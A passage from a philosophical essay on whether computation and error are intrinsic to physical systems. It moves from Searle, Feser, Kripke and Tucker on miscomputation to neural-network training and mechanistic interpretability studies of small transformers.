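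The distinction also affects Searle's claim that programs have no causal powers of their own. He admits that we often explain what a computer does by its program, as when we say that pressing a key had a certain result because the machine was running the text editor vi rather than emacs. He thinks such explanations work only because they refer indirectly to the programmer's intentions, as we might explain the opening of a book by saying that it is *Anna Karenina*. But the two editors leave different physical patterns in the computer's memory, and if a power surge had produced the pattern for vi, pressing the key would have had the same result. The pattern can therefore explain the result without reference to the programmer's intentions, although Searle could fairly answer that this is an explanation by hardware.

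### Feser's argument from real patterns

Feser agrees with a good deal of Searle's argument but reaches a different conclusion. In *From Aristotle to John Searle and Back Again* (2016) he argues roughly as follows:

1. If nature contains no forms or ends, then Searle is right that computation is never intrinsic to anything in nature.
2. Computational descriptions in physics and biology nevertheless track what Dennett calls "real patterns".
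3. The best way to make sense of both points is to give up the assumption that nature contains no forms or ends.

The assumption comes from the "mechanical philosophy" of Galileo, Descartes, Boyle and Newton, which tried to do without Aristotle's formal and final causes, that is, forms and ends. Feser believes that scientists who talk about information, algorithms and software have brought both back under new names. In the blog post *Science, computers, and Aristotle*, Feser (2017) writes that anyone who thinks the brain or the genome is a kind of computer is an Aristotelian, whether or not they realise it.

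Feser connects computation with ends because an algorithm has to have an outcome, and he quotes John Mayfield's description of its instructions as "goal-oriented". The algorithm in an accounting program gets its goal from a programmer. Nobody wrote the genome, so if it really contains instructions for building an organism, their goal cannot come from a user or a designer in the same way. Feser concludes that this goal must be a natural end.

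Premise 1 is plausible if computation requires labels or goals, since it is hard to see how particles and forces alone could supply either. It is less plausible if computation is only a pattern of responses. A reader of the 2017 post made this objection with the example of a robot whose behaviour depends on the voltages in its memory but not on the exact path of each atom there. We can discover which physical differences affect the robot's behaviour by studying causes, and can call what happens to them "computation" without mentioning an observer.

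Feser could answer that causes presuppose ends, as the scholastics thought. But then the case for a robot's ends rests on the general argument about causes and powers. Computation adds nothing to that argument, so anyone unconvinced by the example of salt would have no new reason to accept it.

Searle can accept premise 2. He grants that we might find a pattern of events in a brain that exactly matched the vi program, but he thinks the pattern alone would not be a computation. White's ice cube example also suggests that a pattern can be real and useful for prediction without having a goal. So Feser needs the stronger premise that biologists are literally correct when they call the genome a program. He thinks the burden of proof on this point is shared. In a passage that another reader quotes under his post, he says that Searle also has to show that there are no good arguments *for* intrinsic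 computation.

*Notes on Feser's "From Aristotle..."*, a critical commentary, objects that a computation need not come to an end, since an operating system can run until somebody turns it off. This objection is weak, because an activity such as breathing can have a purpose without having a last step. The commentary's stronger objection is that Feser's choice between mechanism and Aristotle is a false dilemma. Many philosophers who do not believe in substantial forms still think that the heart, Preston's example, has the function of pumping blood because of how hearts evolved or how they help animals survive. If functions of that kind are real, they might also give the genome whatever goals its instructions require.

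*Real algorithms*, a defence of cognitivism, appeals to purpose in a different way. Every process, even a stone's fall, fits some algorithm. One could therefore say that a process is truly algorithmic only if it happens *in order to* reach the algorithm's final state. The difficulty, which *Real algorithms* acknowledges, is that Searle thinks functions involve value judgements and so depend on observers too.

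Feser's basic notion of an end avoids this difficulty because it implies nothing about value, but it is too weak to pick out algorithms. Falling is an end of the stone in the same sense, and the appeal to purpose was meant to exclude the stone. Feser therefore needs the richer kind of end that he finds in living things, which makes his argument more promising for genomes and brains than for physics.

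### Natural computers and manufactured ones

If we combine this argument with Feser's account of artifacts, a genome or a brain might compute because of what it is, whereas a laptop computes only because people have imposed that end on it. This is surprising because laptops would then be computers in a weaker sense than genomes or brains, even though we got the concept of a computer from machines.

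Feser's position is more cautious. According to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2020), in *Aristotle's Revenge* he follows Searle in rejecting the view that brains and genomes run programs, but holds that their directedness to ends contains natural information. He still distinguishes laptops from genomes. Koons makes a similar distinction for household machines, saying that a dishwasher's purpose depends on the intentions of its designer and users.

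We can test the line by asking whether a bacterium computes something in a way that a device with the same responses does not. The bacterium *E. coli* makes large amounts of the enzymes that digest lactose when lactose is present and glucose, which it uses first, is absent. An engineer could build a device with two sensors and a pump that released the same enzymes in the same conditions.

If the computation is the pattern of responses, both systems compute the same thing, and each does so because of its powers and organisation. The device's pattern depends on an engineer only for its origin. If computation requires 0s and 1s, the bacterium seems no better off than the device. A biologist who writes 1 for "present" will say that it computes "lactose and not glucose". If the biologist reverses all the labels, the same responses count as computing "lactose or not glucose". The bacterium's natural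 ends, as Oderberg would describe them, determine which molecules lead to which response, but not which response is 1.

Natural ends might add a reason for the response. Digesting lactose helps the bacterium live and reproduce, while the device releases enzymes for the sake of whoever built it. This difference matters for computation on the mechanistic account, because a system must have the *function* of following its rule. But it is the same difference that Feser found between the vine and the hammock. It concerns whom or what the responses serve, and we would draw it the same way if neither system computed anything.

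Preston would resist the comparison because he thinks our ordinary concept of machine computation applies only to devices whose designers assigned digits to their states. Scientists who say that bacteria compute are, in his view, extending the concept because of important similarities. That may be reasonable, but they have not discovered the same activity in nature. On his account, the laptop computes in the original sense. Feser and Preston agree that the laptop's computing depends on what people have done, but they disagree about whether this makes it a lesser case of computing. The example of the gate does not favour Feser on that point.

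Somebody made the laptop, but that cannot settle the matter either. In *God is an Artificer*, a reply to Feser's 2016 paper, Gaine points out that Aquinas called all natural things artifacts of God. A carpenter can only rearrange existing wood, but Aquinas held that God gives things their substantial forms and their own ends. An artifact could therefore have intrinsic ends if its maker could give it more than an arrangement. Gaine's argument is theological, but it fits with Feser's claim that water made by a chemist in a laboratory still has a substantial form.

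The distinction between genomes and laptops must then rest on the claims that a laptop is only an arrangement of substances and that an arrangement cannot compute intrinsically. The gate supports the first claim, since its parts and wiring explain everything it does. But its pattern of responses does not depend on any user, so if that pattern is enough for computing, an arrangement can compute intrinsically. If the pattern is not enough, Feser still has to explain how a natural end supplies what is missing. He cannot take that explanation from Searle, who treated brains and laptops alike except when a person consciously works through the steps of a calculation.

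## Why an error needs more than a power

A computation can be wrong, but it is hard to see how a power could be. When salt dissolves in water, its solubility manifests, and the salt has done everything that solubility is directed at. So even if the right pattern of responses makes a device a computer, the powers that produce those responses may not explain how the device can make a mistake.

An 8-bit adder is a circuit that takes two whole numbers, each with eight binary digits, and produces a third. Eight binary digits can express any whole number from 0 to 255. Much like a person adding on paper, the circuit works column by column from the right. Each column adds its two digits and any carry from the previous column, outputs one digit, and passes on any carry. The table shows the sum of 200 and 100, with the value of each column at the top.

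| | 256 | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The full sum, 300, needs a ninth digit worth 256. This adder has only eight output wires, so the last carry goes nowhere and the output is 300 − 256, or 44.

Every transistor in the adder has conducted or blocked according to the voltage on its plate, as in the NAND gate. The adder as a whole has a power to output 44 when it receives 200 and 100. If powers are directed at their manifestations, this power is directed at outputting 44.

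Whether 44 is an error depends on what the device is for. Suppose a shop till uses one of these adders to add prices in pence. A customer who buys one item for 200 pence and another for 100 owes 300, so 44 is an error. Suppose an identical adder tracks the position of a dial with 256 marks, numbered from 0 to 255. Turning the dial 200 marks from zero and then another 100 takes the pointer past zero to 44, so the same output is correct. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 256. Its result differs from that of ordinary addition for 32,640 of the 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so an adder that is always correct for the dial would give the till a wrong total for almost half of those pairs.

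The NAND and NOR example depended on which voltage we call 1. Here the till and the dial use the same labels, so fixing the labels does not remove the problem.

### Plus, quus and machines

In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person had always meant a different function, *quus*. The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Everything the person said or did before this question fits quus as well as plus, and so does any mental image they had. Even the thought "I mean plus, not quus" doesn't help, because the sceptic can ask what "plus" meant in that thought. The sceptic concludes that no fact settles which function the person meant.

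Kripke also applied the puzzle to machines, as part of an attack on functionalism, which models mental states on the states of a computer. He left most of this work unpublished, but *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) sets it out from the transcript of a 1984 lecture. One difficulty is that a machine is finite, while addition is defined for infinitely many pairs of numbers. Other functions therefore always agree with addition on every pair the machine can handle.

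If an old calculator suddenly gives 5 as the sum of two large numbers, we say that it has malfunctioned. Feser (2013) explains in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* that this assumes the calculator was running a program for addition. If it was running one for quaddition, 5 may be the right answer. We could ask the programmer which program it was running, but then we are no longer looking for the answer in the machine. The sceptic can also ask whether the programmer had plus or quus in mind.

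In *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, Ramos-Díaz (2026) raises the problem with a very simple device borrowed from the computer scientist Edward Stabler: a conductor that passes on as many voltage pulses as it receives. Suppose that it can carry up to ten pulses and outputs nothing if it receives more. We might say that it computes the identity function, which returns whatever number it is given, but only for inputs up to ten. People on another planet might have a standard rule that returns the same number up to ten and 0 for anything larger. They would call the device perfect. Physics can explain why eleven pulses produce no output, but Ramos-Díaz argues that it cannot settle whether this is a defect.

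Addition modulo 256 is like the other planet's rule, except that people on this planet have a use for it.

### Ross and Feser on the definite form of thought

Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, used Kripke's puzzle to argue that some thinking is not physical. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, gives the argument in three steps, which amount to the following:

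1. Formal thinking, such as adding or drawing a valid inference, has one definite form.
2. No physical process has one definite form.
3. Therefore, formal thinking is not a physical process.

In support of premise 2, Ross describes a function that agrees with addition for 10<sup>40</sup> years and then gives results that are one too large. No machine will last long enough to show a difference. Watching more outputs does not settle which function the machine computes, just as more than one curve will always fit the points on a graph, however many are added.

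Kripke took such cases to show that there is no fact about whether the machine adds. Ross thinks there is a fact, and that the machine does not add. On his view, adding means excluding every rival function, and nothing a machine does excludes them in this way. He concludes that it only simulates addition, or adds "the way puppets walk".

Feser defends premise 1 partly by arguing that denying it is self-defeating. Someone who claims that nobody ever really adds must know what adding would be, and so must already have a thought with a definite form. In *Kripke contra computationalism* (2012), Feser argues against the view that thinking is computation. If a machine computes one function rather than another only because of what somebody has in mind, explaining minds by saying that they compute would be circular.

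Peter Dillard objected that engineers can tell an AND gate from an OR gate, so some physical things do have a definite function. Feser replied that we cannot tell from a circuit's physical properties whether it is a working gate of one kind or a faulty gate of another, because that depends on its designer.

Dillard's other objection matters more for natural ends. Ross accepted the Aristotelian view that causes are directed at their typical effects. But if a match is directed at flame and heat, Dillard objects, then a physical process seems to have a definite outcome. Feser answers that causal powers only approximate the ideal functions we use to describe them, as a circle on a blackboard approximates a perfect circle.

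This answer can be correct even if the powers are definite. The match is directed at flame, and the adder at 44, but it remains open which ideal function, with infinitely many cases, the adder's behaviour belongs to. Ross allows that benzene rings and carbon crystals have definite structures, because a description of them includes the kind of matter they contain. His argument therefore doesn't apply to salt's end, but it implies that nothing in the adder is directed at addition as such.

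### What the adder would do

A believer in dispositions can reply that what a machine *would* do settles much more than what it has done. The reader who raised the robot example in the comments under Feser's 2017 post made this point about quaddition, arguing that someone who knew every physical fact about a computer, including the voltages in its memory, could predict its output for any input. Those predictions should show which program it is running, even if its maker meant it to run another.

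This is a good reply for the 8-bit adder. The adder has a finite number of possible inputs, and its circuits determine an output for each, whether or not anybody ever tries it. If nothing in the circuit will change next year, a function that agrees with addition modulo 256 only until then describes the adder less well than addition modulo 256 does.

However, complete physical knowledge also includes knowledge of any damage. If a transistor cracks and the adder now gives 45 for 200 and 100, a physicist who knew about the crack could predict that output. If the adder computes whatever function describes its outputs, the cracked adder correctly computes a slightly different function, so on this reply 45 is not a mistake.

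One way to allow for error is to describe what the machine would do in ideal conditions. Stabler (1987) argued in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* that the standard account of computing a function can avoid Kripke's criticisms without circularity. In the version Ramos-Díaz discusses, a system computes a function if physical laws guarantee the right outputs when it operates normally for long enough. Following Jeff Buechner, Ramos-Díaz objects that we cannot say what normal operation is until we know which function the system is supposed to compute.

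The charge of circularity seems too strong if "normal" means a certain supply voltage and range of temperatures. An engineer can state these without mentioning addition. But the cracked adder gives 45 even within those limits. To exclude the crack, we need a reason to count the undamaged circuit as the normal one, and Buechner's objection then applies. Also, no voltage or temperature would make the undamaged adder output 300. It would need a ninth output wire, which would make it a different circuit.

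Another suggestion is that the adder is disposed to give the true sum but something masks this disposition, as packing material masks the fragility of a glass. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, reject a similar account of how people follow rules, because at least some of the interfering dispositions are fairly permanent and belong to the person. Their objection fits the adder well, since having only eight output wires is a feature of the adder itself, while the packing is outside the glass.

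Masking is more plausible for a brief disturbance. If a stray electrical pulse flips one digit, the adder might output 45 once while keeping its power to output 44. The output then differs from what the power is directed at. But a fragile glass makes no mistake when packing material keeps it from breaking, so masking a power is not enough for an error.

Podlaskowski (2012), in *Simple tasks, abstractions, and semantic dispositionalism*, discusses the view that dispositions to complete simple tasks determine what people mean by their words. Many think this view avoids the problem of finitude. The adder's columns perform its simple tasks. Each column handles two digits and a carry in the same way, and a longer row of columns could add larger numbers. This is some reason to prefer addition to quus, since no part of the circuit checks whether a number has reached 57. But the same columns suit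 addition modulo 256, and we cannot tell from the missing ninth wire whether an engineer left it out by mistake.

### What a system computes and what it should compute

In *How to Explain Miscomputation*, Tucker (2018) separates the questions that the adder example combines. A system miscomputes when it computes in a way that violates a norm for what it should be computing. A device with a broken battery doesn't miscompute, because it doesn't compute at all. A theory of miscomputation therefore has to explain what a system computes, what it should compute, and how these can differ.

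According to Tucker, a system's internal dispositions alone fix a complete mapping from possible inputs to possible outputs, including inputs the system never receives. This mapping and the actual inputs determine what the system actually computes. The designer's plans and the system's place in a larger machine make no difference. To compute, the system must also be a mechanism whose parts work together to produce its behaviour, and the mapping must be medium-independent. The system's digits correspond to the differences it responds to. For example, if every voltage up to 5 volts has the same effect on the outputs, all those voltages count as one digit.

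What the system *should* compute depends at least partly on something outside it, such as a designer's intentions, an evolutionary history or a role in a larger system. Tucker does not need to choose between these, because any of them can conflict with the system's internal dispositions. An engineer may want a component that distinguishes three ranges of voltage but build one that distinguishes only two. A lesion may cause part of an animal's brain to compute a different function from the one the animal needs.

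The norm can still describe purely internal behaviour, such as "When the input is above 5 volts, output more than 5 volts." But whatever makes this the right behaviour for the component lies outside it.

By this division, the adders in the till and the dial both compute addition modulo 256, but the one in the till should compute ordinary sums. Tucker also allows that conflicting norms may apply to one device. If the till and the dial shared an adder, its output of 44 would violate the till's norm and satisfy the dial's. The stray pulse needs separate treatment, because Tucker assumes for simplicity that nothing masks a system's dispositions.

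Fresco and Shagrir, in *The Challenge of Miscomputation*, present a dilemma for theories that build a norm into computing itself. If the norm is to compute one specific function, a system that does not compute that function does not compute at all. If the norm is only to compute some function, any system that computes satisfies it. Tucker avoids the dilemma because, on his account, a system can compute whether or not it satisfies any norm.

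Other philosophers would describe the till differently. Dewhurst argues in *Mechanistic miscomputation* that a programmer's error cannot make a mechanism miscompute if the mechanism is working correctly in the physical sense. But Piccinini, in *The Importance of Miscomputation*, counts mistakes by designers, programmers and users as sources of miscomputation. In *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, Dewhurst (2020) rejects miscomputation altogether and recognises only hardware problems and programming errors.

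Perhaps, then, the till's designer made the mistake rather than the adder, but this is mostly a question of who or what to blame. On either description, 44 is wrong because somebody wanted the total price. Even the crack is a hardware problem only because somebody wanted a working adder, since the cracked silicon still conducts as its physical properties allow.

The disagreement with Piccinini is more substantial. On his mechanistic account, a system computes only if it has the function of computing, and he thinks its function and context also help determine what it computes. Suppose a component responds differently to three ranges of voltage, but the machine around it uses only two digits. Piccinini holds that the component also uses two digits, while Tucker thinks it uses three and the larger machine loses one of the distinctions.

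In a comment on an earlier draft, Tucker's *Miscomputing Individualistically*, Piccinini said that we should group a faulty device's voltages into digits as its proper function requires, and then see which digits actually go in and come out. He complained that the draft had misread him as holding that a device always computes what it should.

Tucker objects that Piccinini's method can find a computation where there is none. If damage leaves an output stuck at 2 volts, that voltage may still count as a 0 by the standards of a working device, but the inputs no longer affect it. Requiring a faulty device to have the right internal organisation before we say that it computes does not solve the whole problem. Suppose a device should treat anything up to 3 volts as 0 and anything above 5 volts as 1, but damage makes it respond identically to every voltage up to 6. It then receives two inputs of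 6 volts and outputs 3. By Piccinini's method, the device has turned 1 and 1 into 0, although it no longer responds differently to 6 volts and 3 volts. For Tucker, it has turned 0 and 0 into 0, and its fault is that it groups the voltages wrongly.

Piccinini asked in turn how anyone could choose among the countless ways of grouping voltages without appealing to a purpose. Tucker answers that we should follow the differences the device responds to, which seems good enough for an adder. But this implies that solar systems may also compute something, since their parts interact in an organised way. Tucker is willing to accept this but offers a compromise in which an outside function determines *whether* a system computes and the system's internal dispositions determine *which* function it computes. On all these views, the adder's powers alone do not make 44 an error.

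### A failing heart and dry salt

Kroes (2001), in *Technical Functions as Dispositions*, argues that treating the functions of technical artifacts as dispositions comparable to solubility is a mistake in principle. The cracked adder illustrates one difficulty. It has lost its disposition to output 44, but it still has whatever function it had before. A neo-Aristotelian might hope that an intrinsic end can likewise outlast a lost power and so provide an internal norm.

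Tucker observes that a heart is disposed both to pump blood and to make a noise, but it is only supposed to pump. A heart that no longer pumps has failed, while a salt crystal that stays dry has not failed at anything, even if dissolving is its end.

Part of the difference is that the dry salt has never been in the conditions for dissolving, whereas a damaged heart may receive blood and the right electrical signals and still not pump. But it is hard to describe a case in which salt fails to dissolve even in the right conditions. Salt stays solid in water that already holds as much salt as it can, but then the conditions are wrong. If a crystal stayed solid in plenty of fresh water, a chemist would look for a coating or suspect that it was not salt. This is to be expected on Oderberg's view, because solubility is part of salt's essence, and a crystal that lost it could not remain even a defective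 example of salt.

Koons defines what a substance is supposed to do by the powers that belong to its nature. An animal can lose a power to injury or disease and remain the same kind of animal, so its nature can include a power it no longer has. An animal with a failing heart therefore does not meet the standard set by its nature. Salt cannot fail to meet its standard, so saying that salt is supposed to dissolve adds nothing to saying that it is soluble.

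The norm that a heart should pump comes from the heart's role in the animal, so Tucker and a neo-Aristotelian can both say that it comes from outside the organ. They may disagree about whether the animal's own norms come from its nature or from evolution and survival. The example does not settle that question, but it makes an intrinsic norm plausible only for things that can be defective examples of their kind.

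A crack in an adder's silicon can make it a defective adder, but the cracked material is still just as much silicon. Feser says that people impose a computer's functions on it from outside, so he should agree that the norm for the adder does not come from the natural ends of its materials.

It is also unclear whether a natural end could ever be a norm for addition. Suppose an animal has an organ for tracking its food stores, and the organ registers 44 after the animal hides 200 nuts and then 100 more. If the animal then starves because it searches for too few nuts, its nature might make the reading of 44 an error. But if natural powers only approximate ideal functions, as Feser holds, the animal's nature would not favour addition over a rival function that differs from it only for numbers of nuts no animal could store.

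That much indeterminacy would be harmless. If a shopkeeper wants the till to show 300 for prices of 200 and 100, that makes 44 the wrong total, even if nothing determines what the till should show for prices too large for anyone to enter. Ross's argument is about what it takes to grasp a function with infinitely many cases, but an error in one sum requires only a standard that covers that sum.

The cat-sorting chip can be wrong in the same way as the till. Suppose it receives a photograph of a cat and displays "dog". If its circuits did every multiplication and addition correctly, then "dog" is the output that the chip's powers are directed at, given those pixels and weights. By Tucker's division, the chip computes a function that pairs this photograph with "dog", and this is an error because people want a function that pairs it with "cat". Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level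 intelligence*, holds that machine-learning algorithms, like older programs, respond only to the physical properties of representations and not to the meanings that people associate with them. Someone can reject his conclusion that these machines merely simulate intelligence and still agree that the chip's powers do not supply the standard that makes "dog" wrong. A cracked transistor could also make the chip display "dog", but an engineer could find that fault by checking the arithmetic, whereas finding the first error requires knowing that the animal was a cat.

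## What training changes in a digital machine

The cat-sorting chip pairs photographs with labels by a rule that nobody wrote and that depends on weights set by a training procedure. This can make the chip's behaviour seem more its own than that of an adder, in which an engineer planned every wire. A network with a single weight is enough to show what training does.

### One step of training

Suppose the network multiplies its input by its weight, which starts at 0.5. For an input of 2, the output is 1. The person who prepared the training data wants an output of 2, which is the *target*. The *loss* measures the error, here as half the squared difference between output and target, or ½ × (1 − 2)² = 0.5.

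The procedure then works out the *gradient*, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. For this network, the gradient is the output minus the target, multiplied by the input:

(1 − 2) × 2 = −2

The negative sign means that a larger weight would reduce the loss. The procedure multiplies the gradient by a small number, the *learning rate*, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is

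0.5 − 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7

and the output for the same input rises to 1.4. Two more steps bring it to 1.64 and then to about 1.78, as the weight approaches 1. A larger network does the same thing with thousands or billions of weights at once.

Nothing in this arithmetic makes 2 the right answer. If the target had been 0, the gradient would have been 2, and the same procedure would have lowered the weight to 0.3.

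### What changes in the chip

A computer stores a weight as a row of binary digits. In one common kind of memory, each digit is held by a tiny capacitor that is either charged or uncharged. In the usual 32-digit format, 0.5 and 0.7 differ in twelve digits, so a training step that changes a weight from 0.5 to 0.7 changes the charge on twelve capacitors. It doesn't change the conductivity of the silicon, the thresholds of the transistors or the wiring.

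But the device as a whole now has a different disposition. It outputs 1.4 for an input of 2, and it would output 2.1 instead of 1.5 for an input of 3, which was not in the training data.

Training gives the device a new disposition, even though it was already true that the device would output 1.4 if its memory held 0.7. Before training, the device could acquire this disposition but did not yet have it. Similarly, a blacksmith who hardens a blade gives it a new power, even though the blade would already have cut better if it had been hard. It also seems reasonable to count the weight as part of the device, like the wiring, because the weight stays the same while inputs come and go.

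The new disposition is arguably the device's own. An exact duplicate, including the stored charge, would respond the same way. The charge affects the output whether or not anyone reads it as 0.7. And in a large network, no programmer wrote out the disposition or could have predicted the weights.

The points about duplicates and interpretation apply equally to an adder, so only the lack of an author is special to training. People who choose a network's targets can still impose an end on it without choosing its weights. Covering a trellis is likewise the gardener's end, even though the gardener doesn't choose where each tendril of the vine goes. Because no one planned how the network would work, the people who chose its targets may have to investigate it to find out.

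The training procedure itself looks more like something with a goal. If the weight starts at 3 instead of 0.5, it still approaches 1, and if a stray pulse changes it partway through training, later steps bring it back. Kodaj calls this plasticity. But the procedure resembles his marble in a bowl more than his rat in a maze. It always moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss, so in a larger network it can get stuck where every small change makes the loss worse, even if much better weights exist elsewhere. Somebody else also chooses the target, as with the temperature setting on a thermostat. Once training stops, nothing corrects the weights.

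### Copying the weights

An engineer can read the weights from one chip and write them into another, which then gives the same answers without any training. The other chip may store digits differently, for example in loops of transistors instead of capacitors. This suggests an argument against grounding learned abilities in the natural ends of materials:

1. A learned ability can be copied to hardware made of different materials.
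2. If a material has an end because of what it is, copying numbers cannot give that end to a different material.
3. Therefore, a learned ability is not an intrinsic end of the material.

The argument seems sound about silicon, but it does not show that the ability is unreal or that it belongs only to the engineer's description. For example, a steel copy of a brass key really does turn the lock.

Being able to copy a form also doesn't show that it is merely imposed. Aristotle held that human reproduction passes on the human form, but he didn't conclude that this form is an accidental arrangement of the child's matter. A neo-Aristotelian can reply that a child grows from within, whereas the chip receives its weights through a connector that somebody built. This reply is fair, but it relies on the distinction between the vine and the hammock, not on the fact that weights can be copied.

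The weights are also useless without a device that reads them correctly. If a program reads the 32 binary digits for 0.7 as a whole number, it gets 1,060,320,051. The ability to sort cats therefore belongs to the circuits, the program and the weights together, not to the copied numbers alone. The argument may need revising for hardware if what it has learned is harder to copy.

### Feser on machine learning

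The training example fits the claim in Feser's February 2026 post that machine learning, like earlier AI, responds only to the physical form of symbols. The procedure used the numbers 2, 1 and 2 regardless of what they stood for. If somebody swapped the labels "cat" and "dog" on every training photograph, the same procedure would produce a chip that labels cats as dogs.

Feser compares AI with stage magic. We know Penn and Teller's tricks are not real magic, however good they are, because we know what kind of methods stage magicians use. He likewise thinks AI can only simulate intelligence, which he defines as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

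This claim is about methods, not about which tasks AI can do. Feser blurs the difference when he says that AI programs can often be "tripped up" in ways that reveal a lack of understanding. He adds that more data might remove such failures but would only make the simulation more convincing. However, failures are not much evidence that a program lacks understanding if success is not evidence that it understands.

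One reader commented under the post that language models "can't even add". That claim about ability is false of at least some models. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of the language model Llama added two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. This result does not refute Feser's argument, which does not depend on the reader's claim.

A better objection is that nerve cells also respond to the physical properties of signals, not their meanings. Feser can accept this, because he agrees with Ross that formal thinking is not a physical process. But his argument about machines then depends on Ross's. Someone who rejects Ross's argument can say that the brain understands meanings even though none of its cells do, and that a trained network might too.

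### An algorithm nobody wrote

A network may follow a definite method that researchers can find, even if it understands nothing. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. This works like the dial in the adder example, but with 113 marks. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

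For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the training pairs, the network memorised the answers. It then gradually developed a general method, while its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. After about 9,400 passes, a part of the training procedure that keeps weights small began removing the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%.

The method that the researchers found uses trigonometry:

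1. Turn each number *n* into a position on a circle, given by cos(*wn*) and sin(*wn*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113. If *k* is 14, adding 1 to the number moves the position by 14/113 of a turn.
2. Combine the positions of *a* and *b* into the position of *a* + *b*, using the rule cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and a similar rule for the sine.
3. For each possible answer *c*, calculate cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer.
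4. Add the results for several values of *k*. The waves all peak together at the correct answer and largely cancel out elsewhere.

The network used five key frequencies (values of *k*): 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Of the 512 neurons in its hidden layer, 433 closely followed a simple trigonometric formula with only one of these frequencies. The loss rose significantly when the researchers removed any key frequency from the output, and fell by 70% when they kept only the key frequencies.

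This looks like a discovery, because no programmer put the trigonometry there and removing a frequency has the same effect whatever anyone calls it. But whether the network's circular pattern counts as addition depends on how we label the inputs and outputs. Suppose we rename each one by doubling its number modulo 113, so that 1 becomes 2 and 100 becomes 87. The network still adds modulo 113, but the frequency that was 14 is now 7. If we instead swap only the names 3 and 4, the network no longer adds, since 1 + 2 now gives 4. The circular pattern is still in the network after either change.

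As with the adder, the standard of success came from outside the network. Its early answers for new pairs were errors because the researchers wanted the correct sums.

Networks can learn different methods for the same task. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues named the trigonometric method the "clock" and showed that networks can also learn another method, the "pizza", or run several in parallel. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, although a circular method might seem more natural.

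Two different methods can produce the same outward behavior. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes two small networks, one with feedback between its units and one without, whose outputs follow the same law after a set delay. Testing those outputs could never tell the networks apart, but recording from a single unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is after about 17 trials. A believer in powers can say that the two networks have the same power as wholes but derive it from parts that work differently.

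### Many explanations for one network

Looking inside a network does not always lead to a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or". The network was small enough that they could check every possible explanation of certain kinds.

The researchers first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still gave all the right answers on their own. They found 85, and on average they could interpret the neurons of each circuit as logic gates in about 536 ways. They also started with two algorithms for "exclusive or" and looked for places in the network that matched the intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways in total.

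These numbers arise partly because a neuron's activity can take more than two values. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if any activity above 0 counts as a 1, but an AND gate if only an activity of 2 does. The ambiguity between NAND and NOR does not contribute to the numbers, because the researchers did not count interpretations that differed only by swapping 0 and 1.

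The problem grew with network size. When each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

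Some of these explanations are compatible. If 85 parts of a network can each compute "exclusive or" alone, perhaps the network has 85 overlapping parts with that power, just as several sets of pillars might each be able to hold up a roof. Describing a neuron as an OR gate does conflict with describing it as an AND gate, but someone who believes in powers can reject both descriptions. Tucker's rule is to group a system's states by the differences the system responds to. If later neurons respond differently to 0, 1 and 2, this neuron has three values and is not a simple logic gate. The drawback is that the network may then have no algorithm as simple as the ones the researchers tested.

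Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation of a network may not need to be unique if we only want it to help us predict and control the network. They point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise accepts that several mappings can connect a network with an abstract description of it, and uses such descriptions to compare networks. Someone who thinks that a network has a natural end of running one particular algorithm would find this harder to accept, because a natural end is not supposed to depend on what we find useful.

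### Any algorithm in any network

Méloux and colleagues considered only simple mappings between algorithms and networks. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, essentially any network matches any algorithm for its task.

One example is a sentence about Juana and Kristi that ends with "Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A possible algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. To test whether a language model uses this algorithm, researchers run the model on two sentences that give the names in different orders. They then replace the part of its internal state that supposedly records the order in one sentence with the corresponding part from the other. If the model uses the algorithm, its answer should change exactly as the algorithm predicts.

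The result depends on what counts as a part of the internal state. The strictest mapping allows only sets of particular neurons. A linear mapping also allows weighted sums of the activity of many neurons. An unrestricted mapping allows any reversible way of redescribing the state, however complicated.

The theorem about unrestricted mappings rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is infinite.
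- Different inputs always lead to different internal states, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some internal state would lead to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit into the layers of the network in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

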